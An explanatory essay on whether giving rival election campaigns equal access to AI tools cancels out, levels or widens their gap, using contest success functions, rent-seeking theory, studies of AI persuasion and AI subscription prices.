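# When Equal Access to a Tool Cancels Out, and When It Widens the Gap Between Rich and Poor Rivals

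## The claim that equal access cancels out

In a contest, what one side gains depends on doing better than a rival, however well or badly it does in absolute terms. Elections, lawsuits, most advertising and competition for jobs are all contests. When a new tool makes both sides better, people often conclude that its effects cancel out and the result is what it would have been anyway. The idea predates artificial intelligence. The German economist Wolfgang Stützel coined the term "paradox of competition" for measures that would help one firm or country acting alone but help nobody once all of them do the same. If the effects of AI in election campaigns do cancel out, AI is a smaller worry there than it seems. If they don't, AI may still shift power from poorer candidates to richer ones, or the reverse, even if anyone can buy it.

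Suppose two candidates for the same seat get the same AI tool for making advertisements. One has $900,000 to spend and the other has $100,000. Does the tool change either candidate's chances of winning?

The case is simplified but not far-fetched. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI and more than $137 million spent promoting them, compared with less than $50,000 for the 2024 campaigns (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The total for the 2026 midterms reached $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The true sums are probably higher, since the group described an earlier count as a minimum in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*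 (2026). This money was spent on getting people to see the ads, so someone still had to pay for the audience, whatever AI did to the cost of making a video.

### Why the effects might cancel

According to the cancelling argument, each candidate's chances depend on how their advertising compares with their rival's, because voters choose between the two. Both campaigns use the same tool, so it improves their advertising in the same proportion. The relative quality of their advertising, and so each candidate's chance of winning, doesn't change.

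This reasoning is attractive partly because it applies however powerful the tool is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and human persuaders argue for British policy positions in text conversations with members of the public. The AI moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and done about eight hours of paid research on them. That gap is alarming if one party has the AI and its rival has only the debaters. If both parties have the AI, a voter who hears from both meets two excellent advocates, and the 4.6-point advantage need not affect the result.

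When critics object that one side usually adopts a tool first, a defender of the argument can reply that the side that is behind has the most reason to catch up, and that the vendor will sell to it too. But in American campaigns, Democrats have been slow to catch up even though they could have bought similar tools. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one party would do most of the AI campaigning in 2026, and that this could give it a "systematic advantage" if the technology worked even partially. The first half of the forecast came true. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88% of the spending in Rogelberg's October figures, and Deck attributes 90% of the AI-generated advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups.

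The weak point in the argument is the phrase "in the same proportion". Suppose one candidate spends $900,000 and the other $100,000, and the tool doubles the effect of every dollar. The richer candidate still leads by nine to one. If the tool instead gives each campaign the equivalent of another $100,000 of advertising, the lead shrinks to five to one, because the addition doubles the poorer campaign's total but raises the richer one's by only a ninth. Doubling leaves the candidates' chances unchanged only if the election depends on the ratio between the two campaigns. If it depends on the difference, doubling helps the richer candidate, whose lead grows from $800,000 to $1.6 million. Contest formulas, which turn the two sides' efforts into chances of winning, make this distinction exact. The claim that "both sides improve equally" can't be checked until we know whether the improvement is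 proportional or fixed, and whether the ratio or the difference matters.

### Why cheap tools might help the poorer side

Optimists argue that AI lets poorer candidates do things they could not do before. Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) suggests that underfunded challengers can now compete with well-financed incumbents because campaign messages cost so much less to produce. *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026), a column in Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants, says that AI cuts the production time of television ads from weeks to hours and lets candidates for minor offices afford TV advertising, which they used to be priced out of. The magazine's readers buy and sell these services, so the column's enthusiasm calls for some skepticism, but the mechanism is sound.

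Suppose two candidates have budgets of $900,000 and $100,000, and a television spot costs $50,000 to make. After paying for one spot each, they have $850,000 and $50,000 left for airtime, a ratio of seventeen to one. If the tool brings the production cost close to zero, they have about $900,000 and $100,000 left, or nine to one. This helps the poorer candidate a lot, but even free production cannot bring the ratio of airtime below the ratio of the budgets. The gap between the amounts they can spend on airtime also stays at $800,000.

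The richer candidate may also find uses for the tool that the poorer one cannot afford. Suppose a campaign can double the effect of its airtime by spending $100,000 to try out dozens of versions on test audiences. The richer campaign pays for the tests and ends up with the equivalent of $1.6 million in airtime. The poorer one would have to spend its whole budget on them, so it skips them and stays at $100,000. The ratio is now sixteen to one, close to what it was originally.

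The Davis Vanguard article argues that insurgents are already benefiting, and cites the success of candidates backed by AI companies. Of twenty candidates in the Texas and North Carolina primaries who received money connected to AI interests, only one lost. These donation results don't show what a cheap video tool does for a candidate without donors, and donors tend to back people who were likely to win anyway. People had the same hope for the internet a generation ago, and researchers have long studied whether small parties gained from it.

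### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, who co-founded Microsoft Research India in 2005, began with similar hopes for computers in poor communities but had given them up after about fifty research projects. In a column in Communications of the ACM, *On Turbocharged, Heat-Seeking, Robotic Fishing Poles*, he says technology is only "an amplifier of human intent and capacity." *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* presents his thesis at greater length and contrasts it with an additive view, in which a computer brings some fixed benefit to whoever receives it. Toyama argues that a tool instead multiplies what its user can already do and wants to do, so those who start with more get more out of it. He attributes the widening gap to differences in access, capacity and motivation.

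Differences in access to technology are known as the "digital divide". Technology costs money to buy, run, maintain and replace. Its makers also design for customers who can pay. Africa has perhaps two thousand languages, for example, but nearly all the software used there is in European ones.

Even when access is equal, people differ in capacity, which Toyama thinks may be the greatest obstacle. He imagines giving a university researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village identical computers with internet connections, and twenty-four hours to raise as much money as possible for a charity. The researcher will raise far more, thanks to education, contacts and self-confidence. Something similar happened with telecentres, the village internet centres that governments and charities set up in poor countries. Many closed within months or years because they could not cover their costs,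 and the few that did well nearly always had a devoted organisation or a gifted entrepreneur behind them.

People also differ in motivation, meaning what they choose to do with the tool. Villagers with a new computer mostly played games and watched films. Toyama does not blame them, because someone who grew up on a half-acre farm, where pests and weather affected the harvest more than hard work did, has learned that effort rarely brings rewards. Differences in motivation need not follow wealth. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that Republicans use AI advertisements more because their party views the technology more favourably. If he is right, the split in 2026 came from willingness and had little to do with money.

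Toyama's account of capacity is persuasive, and it shows that the same tool need not bring the same benefit. In a contest, though, multiplication alone does not widen the ratio between rivals, as the doubling example showed. The ratio grows in the richer side's favour only if its multiplier is larger than its rival's, so differences in access, capacity and motivation have to produce that larger multiplier in each case. The fundraising story does not quite establish this, because the researcher would probably out-raise the farmer without a computer too, and we don't learn whether the computer makes that lead larger or smaller. Mark Warschauer's research on schools, which Toyama summarises, provides better support. It found that computers helped well-run schools with strong teachers and did nothing for struggling ones, or harmed them.

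A reply to Toyama in Boston Review accepts that technology amplifies users' capacity but argues that this capacity isn't fixed, because a person's skill depends on the tool. For example, the writer's three-year-old son could find and play his favourite game on an iPhone. The reply concludes that engineers can design tools that mainly benefit people with little money or schooling, and urges them to do so. This matters for AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language, because a beginner needs less skill to use them than to use film-editing software. Toyama himself acknowledges that computers in American public libraries benefit poorer users, which he attributes to a higher basic level of education. So amplification looks more like a strong tendency than a law, and its strength varies with the tool.

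### Relative and absolute payoffs

The claim applies only to contests, and many valuable activities are not contests. A lawsuit has a relative payoff because the claimant wins only if the defendant loses, so a better brief is worth less once the other side has a better brief too. Software that helps people write clear wills has an absolute payoff, since each person's will is just as useful when others have clear wills too. A single campaign can contain both kinds of payoff. An attack advertisement works by lowering the opponent's standing relative to the candidate's, so an equally good attack in return can undo it. A Vietnamese translation of the polling hours helps the voters who read it, whether or not the other party has translated them too.

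Where the payoff is absolute, the cancelling argument does not apply, because no rival's improvement can take the benefit away. The worry about amplification also changes. Toyama cites work from 1970 by Phillip Tichenor and colleagues, who found that better-off people absorb more from the mass media, so a public information campaign can teach everyone something and still widen the gap in knowledge. A less educated listener who learns how to avoid a disease has gained, even though a richer neighbour has gained more, but if the campaign explains how to get one of ten places at a good school, the same listener may end up worse off than before the broadcast.

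Many cases are mixed. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised nearly 15 pence more per person. If donors give a fixed sum to charity, charities are rivals, and giving each of them an AI would only move money between them. If good appeals make people more generous overall, most of the benefit is absolute. The experiment included only one charity, so we can't tell from it which is true.

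### Cancel, level, amplify

In contests proper, a tool that both sides get can have three effects on their chances of winning, compared with before either side had it. It cancels out if the chances stay the same, levels if the poorer side's chance rises, and amplifies if the richer side's chance rises. Both sides keep buying tools that cancel out because having the tool is nearly always better than being without it when the rival has it.

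Equal access to a tool cancels out when it leaves each rival's chance of winning unchanged, even if those chances were unfair to begin with. If a candidate had a one-in-twenty chance before everyone got the tool and still has that chance afterward, the tool has cancelled out completely.

Equal access can still do harm when it gives no rival an advantage. If every shop in a town opens two hours longer, each pays more in wages while total sales stay much the same, though customers gain some convenience. In politics, voters may fare worse than those customers. One advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up speech about God and gender. Talarico answered that his opponents were lying. Ridout warned that candidates may spend more time rebutting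 fabrications, and that some voters may stop believing anything. All of that could happen without changing either candidate's odds. Some experimental evidence supports the worry about voters. The people Hackenburg and colleagues studied were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive. The same researchers note that AI persuasion could instead leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces.

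A reader judging a new case can start by identifying the rivals, what the winner gets and who decides. The next step is to find what the tool leaves scarce. In the opening example, videos have become cheap, but airtime and voters' attention are still scarce, and the richer candidate can buy nine times as much airtime. The reader should also check that access is really equal, which takes more than a common price. A campaign also needs someone who can run the tool. Even when two customers have identical access, Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the company that supplies the model can tilt the contest by deciding which positions it will argue for. Finally, the reader should check whether both sides had the tool in each finding. The Wesleyan figures record who paid for AI advertisements, but not how many votes the advertisements moved. An experiment with one persuader and one listener measures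 how strong the tool is, but not what happens when a rival uses it on the same listener.

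## How to work out whether equal access changes the odds

To find out what a tool does to the candidates with $900,000 and $100,000, we need a contest formula, or what economists call a contest success function. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who in 1980 modelled how interest groups spend money to win favours from government. In Tullock's formula, the chance that side 1 wins is

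p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two sides' efforts and r is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a given lead in effort raises the chance of winning. This is the ratio form. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, because multiplying both by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort earns one ticket. The richer candidate holds nine tickets in ten, so they win 90% of the time. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain r in terms of noise in their survey of these formulas, *Contest functions*. When r is close to zero, luck decides nearly everything. As r grows, the side with more effort wins more reliably, and at the limit it always wins. Economists call that limiting case an all-pay auction, since every bidder pays and only the highest bidder gets the prize.

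### When cheaper effort cancels exactly

So far the efforts are simply given. Suppose instead that each side decides how much to do. Side 1 thinks winning is worth V₁ dollars and pays c₁ dollars for each unit of effort, so its expected profit is V₁p₁ − c₁x₁. It keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when

V₁ · r x₁ʳ⁻¹ x₂ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)² = c₁

Multiplying both sides by x₁ makes this much simpler:

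r V₁ p₁ p₂ = c₁x₁

The right-hand side is the amount side 1 spends. The same steps for side 2 give r V₂ p₁ p₂ = c₂x₂, and dividing one equation by the other leaves

x₁/x₂ = (V₁/c₁) / (V₂/c₂)

If both sides get a tool that halves the cost of a unit of effort, the two halvings cancel in the last equation, so the ratio of efforts and the chances of winning don't change. Each side's spending also stays the same, because it equals r times the value of winning times p₁p₂, and none of those has changed. Each side therefore gets twice as much effort for the same spending.

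The running example fits this account if the seat is worth $10 million to the richer candidate's backers and about $1.1 million to the poorer candidate's. With r = 1, p₁p₂ is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so each side chooses to spend 9% of what the seat is worth to it, which is $900,000 for the richer side and $100,000 for the poorer.

The odds also depend on how the cost of effort rises. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (Reichel, 2025) models a triathlon in which effort costs more the more of it an athlete has already put in, and in which swimming in someone else's wake lowers the cost of the rest of the race. A saving that two athletes share still cancels out. But because cost rises with the square of effort, the odds are the square root of what they would be if cost rose in a straight line. If one athlete values the prize nine times as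 much as the other, that athlete's odds of winning are three to one, or 75%, instead of nine to one.

Equal access to AI can widen the gap between rivals if it changes how quickly the work gets harder. Imagine two campaigns whose hundredth advertisement is much harder to make than their first, because staff get tired and run out of ideas. Suppose both get the same AI tool, which makes every advertisement easier to make and the hundredth as easy as the first. The stronger side's chance of winning rises from 75% to 90%, because the growing difficulty of making more advertisements had been limiting its advantage.

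### One pair of budgets, several tools

Campaigns often spend whatever they can raise, so we can also work through the example with budgets fixed at $900,000 and $100,000. With r = 1, the richer candidate has a 90% chance of winning before anyone has the tool.

If the tool doubles what each dollar produces, the candidates have the equivalent of $1.8 million and $200,000, and the richer candidate's chance of winning stays at 90%. If it instead gives each campaign free output worth $200,000, they have the equivalent of $1.1 million and $300,000, and the richer candidate's chance falls to 79%.

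An entry cost instead shifts the odds toward the richer candidate. Suppose a campaign must first spend $50,000 setting up the tool, which then doubles the effect of its remaining money. The richer campaign has $850,000 left, which has the effect of $1.7 million. The poorer one has $50,000 left, which has the effect of $100,000, the amount it started with, so it gains nothing from buying the tool. The richer candidate's chance rises to 94% whether or not the poorer one buys it. A campaign with less than $100,000 would be worse off buying the tool.

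A tool can also change decisiveness. If voters used AI assistants that compared the two candidates' cases carefully, chance might play a smaller part in how they voted, and a lead in effort might count for more. Raising r from 1 to 2 with the budgets unchanged brings the richer candidate's chance of winning to 0.81 / 0.82, or 99%, even though neither side has more or better advertising.

Toyama's amplifier, in which capable users get more out of a tool, can be modelled by giving each campaign a different multiplier. If the tool lets the richer campaign's staff triple their output but the poorer campaign's staff only double theirs, the richer candidate's chance of winning is 93%.

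These figures assume that each side spends its whole budget. Free output has less effect if the sides can choose how much to spend. Suppose each campaign gets free output worth $50,000, and the seat is still worth $10 million and $1.1 million to their backers. Each side then does best by cutting its own spending by $50,000, which leaves total effort and the odds unchanged. Larger amounts do help the poorer side, because it can't cut its spending below zero. At $200,000 the poorer side stops spending, and the richer candidate's chance falls to about 86%. So free output levels a contest mostly when the sides are short of money, and much less when both were already spending as much as they wanted to.

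### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

The ratio form has a rival. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the outcome of a contest might depend on the difference between the two efforts, and proposed the formula

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x₁ − x₂)))

Here k corresponds to r in the ratio form. With k = 1 and effort measured in millions of dollars, the richer candidate's lead of 0.8 gives a 69% chance of winning. Doubling both sides' output doubles the lead to 1.6 and raises the chance to 83%. Giving each side free output worth $200,000 leaves the lead at 0.8 and the chance at 69%.

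| What changes | Effective effort | Richer side's chance, ratio form | Richer side's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $900,000 against $100,000 | 90% | 69% |
| Output doubles for both | $1.8 million against $200,000 | 90% | 83% |
| Free output worth $200,000 each | $1.1 million against $300,000 | 79% | 69% |
| $50,000 entry cost, then output doubles | $1.7 million against $100,000 | 94% | 83% |
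| Decisiveness doubles | $900,000 against $100,000 | 99% | 83% |

A tool that cancels out under one formula widens or narrows the gap under the other. Only the entry cost and the rise in decisiveness help the richer side under both formulas, so they are the safest signs that a tool will widen the gap when nobody knows which formula fits.

The ratio and difference forms give different answers because they treat different things as an equal step. Jia and colleagues note that the ratio form can be rewritten as a difference form in which the logarithm of effort replaces effort. Adding 1% to a campaign's output therefore has the same effect at any size under the ratio form, while adding a dollar's worth has the same effect at any size under the difference form. A tool that doubles output gives both sides an equal step in percentages but a very unequal one in dollars. Giving each side the same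 amount of free output is an equal step in dollars but a very unequal one in percentages.

Real contests may follow neither rule. A voter who has seen an advertisement twenty times learns little from the twenty-first showing, and this saturation can make a tool that would otherwise have cancelled out narrow the gap instead. Suppose each side's impact is x / (x + 0.5), with x in millions of dollars, so that impact grows ever more slowly and never exceeds 1, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total impact. The richer candidate starts with a 79% chance. Doubling both sides' output lowers it to 73%, and further doublings push it towards 50%.

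When a tool multiplies both sides' output by the same factor, it helps the side whose impact grows by the larger percentage when its output rises by 1%. That percentage is the same for both sides under the ratio form, larger for the poorer side with saturation, and larger for the richer side under the difference form.

### Which form fits a real contest

Theory alone can't settle whether equal access changes the odds. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both the ratio form and the difference form from short lists of conditions that a contest might satisfy. The distinguishing condition for the ratio form is that the odds don't change when both efforts are multiplied by the same number. For the difference form, it is that the odds don't change when the same amount is added to both. Assuming the ratio form therefore means assuming that a tool that doubles both efforts cancels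 out, so the formula can't also be evidence that it does. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two conditions, and a real contest need not fit either form exactly.

Still, some facts about a contest suggest which form fits it. The clearest is what happens to a side that does nothing. Under the ratio form it is certain to lose to a rival who spends a single dollar, while under the difference form it keeps some chance. Many candidates who spend almost nothing still get votes, and a few of them win, which counts against the pure ratio form in elections. Hirshleifer, who was thinking of battles, expected the ratio form to fit something like an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never flag, and the difference form to fit where there are refuges, poor information, and victors who tire or get distracted. In politics, a safe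 seat is a refuge, because a party that has held a district for decades can survive being outspent.

It also helps to ask whether luck adds to effort or multiplies it. If each side's performance is its effort plus a random amount, and the better performance wins, the odds depend on the difference in efforts. If luck multiplies effort instead, the odds depend on the ratio, given the right kind of randomness. A judge's good or bad day adds roughly the same amount of noise to any brief, however much work went into it. Luck in whether a video goes viral is closer to multiplying, because it scales up the effect of the effort put in.

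In Jia and colleagues' model of persuasion, a court starts with a view about the defendant's guilt and revises it based on the evidence each side presents. If extra money makes a side's evidence stronger, the chances of winning take the ratio form or something close to it. If money only raises the chance of finding a piece of evidence whose strength is fixed, the chances of winning take a difference form. An AI system that turns known facts into a better argument helps in the first way, one that searches a million emails for one damaging message helps in the second, and the same firm may buy both.

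In principle, data could show which form is right, because the two make very different predictions about contests of different sizes. Under the ratio form, a race with $9 million against $1 million should have the same odds as the running example, while under the difference form with k = 1, the richer side would be practically certain to win. But Jia and colleagues report that the main formulas are almost impossible to tell apart with the data researchers usually have, and one survey they cite concluded that a convincing test would take an unrealistic amount of data.

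Researchers can't observe effort directly, so they use money or troop numbers instead. How well rivals are doing also affects how hard they try. Jia's study of basketball therefore excluded games in which one team led by twenty points or more after three quarters, because coaches rest their best players once a game is decided. It also excluded games late in the season, when some teams have little left to play for. The problem is worse in campaigns, because donors and party committees move money towards races they think are close.

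Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, are more hopeful about contests with very many entrants, such as competitions for research grants. They assume that an entrant wins if its performance, which is partly random, clears a cutoff set so that the number of winners matches the number of prizes. If luck is added to effort, then, among other things, a person's chance must stay the same when everyone's effort rises by the same amount. They suggest estimating the quality of proposals afterwards from their impact and then checking whether the success rates fit a model of this kind, which could be done but would take years.

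### Where the savings go

If a cheaper tool changes neither spending nor odds, it is fair to ask who benefits. Economists call a prize that people compete for without creating anything a rent, and they call the share of its value spent on competing for it rent dissipation. The spending equation from earlier gives this share. When two equal rivals compete under the ratio form with r = 1, p₁p₂ is a quarter, so each spends a quarter of the prize and together they spend half. At r = 2 they spend all of it. With r = 1 and N equal rivals, the share is (N − 1)/N, so ten rivals together spend nine-tenths of the prize.

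None of these figures depends on the cost of effort. If a tool cuts that cost to a tenth, the rivals put in ten times as much effort and spend the same amount. The extra effort may help or harm outsiders, depending on whether it goes into better legal research or more junk mail.

*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who spend effort or money to prove their quality, as a student does by earning a difficult degree. In its basic model, the fraction of the benefit lost to this spending is β / (β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality and σ measures how quickly the action gets easier as a person's quality rises. In the textbook case, both equal 1 and half the benefit is lost. Making the action easier for everyone doesn't change the fraction.

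Their formula also shows when a tool would change the waste. Suppose AI narrows the cost advantage of abler people, so that σ drops from 1 to 0.25, while rewards stay just as steep. The wasted share then rises from 50% to 80%, because abler people have to do far more to stand out. This assumes the observer can still tell people apart, which AI might also change.

Dickson describes the "Tullock paradox", in which interest groups often spend far less on lobbying than the favours they compete for are worth. One possible reason they seem to spend so much less than the theory implies is that the rivals are unequal. In the running example, the two sides together spend $1 million on a seat worth $10 million to one of them and much less to the other. If it were worth $10 million to both, each would spend $2.5 million. The weaker side spends little because it has little at stake, so the stronger side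 doesn't need to spend as much either.

### Why the weaker side gives up

In the running example, the poorer candidate's backers spend $100,000 for a 10% chance at something worth $1.1 million to them, so their expected profit is only about $11,000. If they had to spend another $20,000 just to stay in the race, on software that voters or journalists had come to expect of any serious campaign, they would do better to drop out.

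Greater decisiveness has the same effect. The weaker side's profit is V₂p₂(1 − r p₁), which is negative when r p₁ is greater than 1. With r = 2 and the stakes unchanged, the formula would give the stronger side 99%, and the weaker side would lose money by spending the calculated amount. It would do better to spend nothing, but under the ratio form that can't last, because the stronger side would then cut its own effort to almost nothing and leave an opening for a small attack. If the sides settle at all, they settle into a pattern of unpredictable spending.

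Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw, since people do sometimes surrender. The difference form allows for surrender. In his example, winning is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with k = 0.04. The stronger side spends about 66, the weaker side spends nothing, and the stronger side wins 93.3% of the time. The weaker side still has an expected profit of 6.7, because it has a 6.7% chance of winning without spending anything.

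Surrender is no longer stable if the price of effort halves for both sides. The stronger side would then need to spend only about 42 to defend its position against a rival that does nothing. The weaker side could overtake it by spending about 65 and make a profit of about 21, compared with 3 from surrendering. Cheap tools can therefore draw a side back into a fight it had abandoned, even though the same tools would have increased its disadvantage if budgets were fixed.

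Cheaper tools can also start a fight between equals. Hirshleifer shows that if winning is worth $100 to both sides and k is 0.04, neither has a reason to spend anything, because the first dollar would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth a dollar. At half the price, the first dollar raises that chance by two points, which is worth two dollars, so both start spending. Their chances remain even, and both are worse off than they were without the tool.

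When there are more than two rivals, discouraged ones stay out. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), which studies online competitions where workers choose which contests to enter, gives the exact cutoff for the ratio form with r = 1. At least two players always take part, and anyone else joins only if the prize is worth enough to them, given what stronger rivals are spending. For a third candidate in the running example, the cutoff is $1 million. Total spending is already $1 million, so the candidate's first dollar buys roughly a one-in-a-million chance of winning, which isn't worth a dollar if they value the seat at less than $1 million. Halving everybody's costs doesn't change the cutoff, so under these assumptions a tool that lets each campaign do more per dollar does not bring in new candidates, though one that reduced the fixed cost of running might.

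### When evening the odds raises spending

If inequality keeps spending down, anything that makes a contest more equal may increase spending. The best-known demonstration, *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998), studies limits on political spending by modeling two lobbyists who want the same government contract. The politician gives it to whoever spends more, and the loser doesn't get their money back, so this is an all-pay auction.

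With stakes of $10 million and $1.1 million, their formulas imply that the stronger lobbyist wins about 94% of the time, the weaker one does not bid at all 89% of the time, and total spending averages about $617,000. Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist cannot win by bidding high, because the stronger one can always go higher. If the law limits each lobbyist to $500,000, the weaker one can match the maximum and have an even chance of the contract, which is worth slightly more than the $500,000 it costs. Both lobbyists therefore spend the maximum, each wins half the time, and total spending rises to $1 million. In this example, any cap between about $309,000 and $556,000 increases spending, and a tighter one reduces it.

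Kaplan and Wettstein objected, in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, that real caps are rarely so rigid. After the 1999 Israeli elections, the authorities fined Ehud Barak's party $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance laws, but the party kept its victory. The University of Oregon obeyed strict rules on recruiting college athletes but still spent $3 million on a football locker room. If both sides can exceed a cap at the same extra cost, the cap changes neither the odds nor the total amount spent, but the politician receives smaller bids.

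The objection contains a stronger version of the cancelling result. In this kind of contest, the odds don't depend on the cost of effort, provided that both sides face the same cost and that it rises without sudden jumps, though not necessarily in a straight line. Che and Gale (2006) explain why in their reply. Lobbyists can think in terms of how much to spend instead of how much to bid, and the bigger spender will make the bigger bid, so how large a bid a dollar buys doesn't matter to either side. The same reasoning applies to an AI tool that makes lobbying cheaper for everyone on the same terms, but not to an entry cost, which is a sudden jump.

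The reply also argues that shared costs are the exception. If one lobbyist is the better fund-raiser, it relies more on money, so a limit on money hurts it more, even if both can make up the difference with other kinds of effort. Che and Gale call such a change an "equalizing shift" and prove that it raises the expected total cost of the contest. A simple fine for exceeding the cap does not have this effect, but a punishment that takes the same toll on both lobbyists, such as prison, does. Kaplan and Wettstein are right about a cap that costs both sides the same to get around, and Che and Gale are right about one that hampers the stronger side more. Deciding which kind a particular law resembles requires evidence on actual spending limits.

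A new tool that evens the odds can also make both campaigns spend more. Suppose AI made each of the poorer campaign's dollars nine times as effective and did nothing for the richer one. Under the ratio form with r = 1, the odds would be even, and the campaigns would choose to spend $2.5 million and about $278,000, almost three times as much as before. Helping the weaker side can also hurt it. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies contests in which the rivals' efforts change the value of the prize, as when two lobbyists fund the same candidate and each one's donations make the candidate more likely to be able to return favours. It shows that lowering the underdog's costs in such a contest can leave the underdog worse off.

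### Models with AI in them

Few models of contests include AI explicitly. The most developed is in *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026). Players compete for a prize on the measured quality of their work, which is the sum of what their creative effort and their mechanistic effort produce. Creative effort is more productive for players with more expertise. Mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code or trying thousands of settings, is equally productive for everyone, and AI makes it more productive.

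While AI is weak, creative effort is worthwhile, experts do more of it, and their results are better, so the prize usually goes to the more able. As AI improves, everyone shifts towards mechanistic effort. Beyond some point nobody makes creative effort, all the entries look alike, and the contest no longer shows who is able. AI narrows the gap here because it adds to each side's output, as the free $200,000 did. In this case the weaker side lacks expertise, and narrowing the gap leaves the organiser with less information about the entrants. Qiu and colleagues also find that competition leads the less able to put more into mechanistic effort than they would without rivals, and that larger rewards for top performers counteract this.

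They test the model on nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, using a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each script. In their regressions, more able contestants put in about 50% more creative effort and about the same mechanistic effort, and their scores were roughly 4% better. But the competitions predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the results support only the half of the theory about weak AI and don't test the prediction that entries become identical.

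The verdict also depends on Qiu and colleagues' assumption that AI raises only the part of performance that doesn't need expertise. If a skilled lawyer or campaign strategist gets more out of the same model than a novice does, AI also belongs in the creative term, where it multiplies expertise, and the verdict could switch from "levels" to "amplifies". Qiu and colleagues cite studies of programmers and customer service staff in which novices gained most, but AI systems have been improving at the very jobs they give as examples of creative work, so which term AI belongs in may change from one year to the next.

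*AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models the total amount of manipulation. In the model, AI makes markets more transparent, but rent-seekers also use it to spread false information, which makes markets less transparent. Transparency stabilises only when these effects balance, so a stronger push towards transparency goes with more manipulation in the long run. This result follows almost directly from how the equation is set up. The model can't show whether rich or poor rent-seekers gain, because all rent-seekers are identical in equilibrium.

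*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) notes the surge in research grant applications, which others have linked to AI, and the possibility that AI will bring the cost of effort close to zero. It leaves open the central question of whether AI replaces applicants' own effort or makes that effort more valuable, which it says would require a different model. If AI replaces effort, a poorly staffed university can submit proposals that look as good as a rich one's, but if AI makes effort more valuable, a university with a grants office and experienced colleagues to read drafts will pull further ahead.

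## How to check whether access is really equal

The running example assumed that the two campaigns had the same tool. Real rivals usually share only the ability to sign up with the same vendor. One campaign may then use the vendor's best model while the other uses a cheap one, or run five hundred copies while the other runs one. The first campaign's staff may also be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and it may have ten years of local voter records for the tool to use while its rival has only a spreadsheet from last spring.

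*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sorts such differences into availability, quality and quantity. It covers AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks for someone with little supervision. An agent may be unavailable because nobody sells it in the user's country, because the law forbids it, or because the user can't afford it or can't operate it in their own language. Quality covers the model's intelligence, speed and reliability, the outside systems it can use, and its disposition, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly at a help desk. Quantity is the number of agents a user can run. The paper treats the user's own skill and knowledge as complements that affect how much the agents are worth.

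One paper argues that agents differ from earlier technology because a person with many agents is more like an employer than the owner of a better tool, and agents can compete with each other directly. The paper is mostly argument, so the size of these differences has to be estimated from prices and experiments.

### What each price buys

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT both have a free basic version and several better paid ones. The table draws on Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, as it stood on 30 November 2026, and on OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. The $8 and $20 ChatGPT prices are those OpenAI announced in early 2026. The entry for free ChatGPT accounts comes from Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), which describes them as of August.

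| Monthly price | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Limited use; no scheduled tasks | Unlimited text chat, but only with the smallest model |
| $8 | No plan | Go: more images and uploads than the free plan |
| $20 | Pro: more use; Fable, the top public model, costs extra | Plus: the top model, GPT-6 Astra, in work and coding tools |
| $100 | Max: five times Pro's usage; Fable for up to half of it | Pro 100: adds GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra |
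| $200 | Ultra: ten times Pro's weekly usage | Pro 200: more use than Pro 100 |
| $500 | No plan | Pro 500: the most use, and much faster versions of two models |

Low-end AI access has become cheaper and better. Google cut its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). But unlimited chat with the smallest model equalises how much people can use AI without equalising its quality. Claude's free users also can't hand off or schedule tasks, which illustrates a distinction Sharp and colleagues draw between having a model and having a working agent.

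Whether $500 a month is a barrier depends on who is paying. It comes to $6,000 a year, which is 6% of the poorer campaign's budget and less than 1% of the richer one's. Both campaigns could afford that, but a tenant fighting over a $900 deposit could not sensibly pay it.

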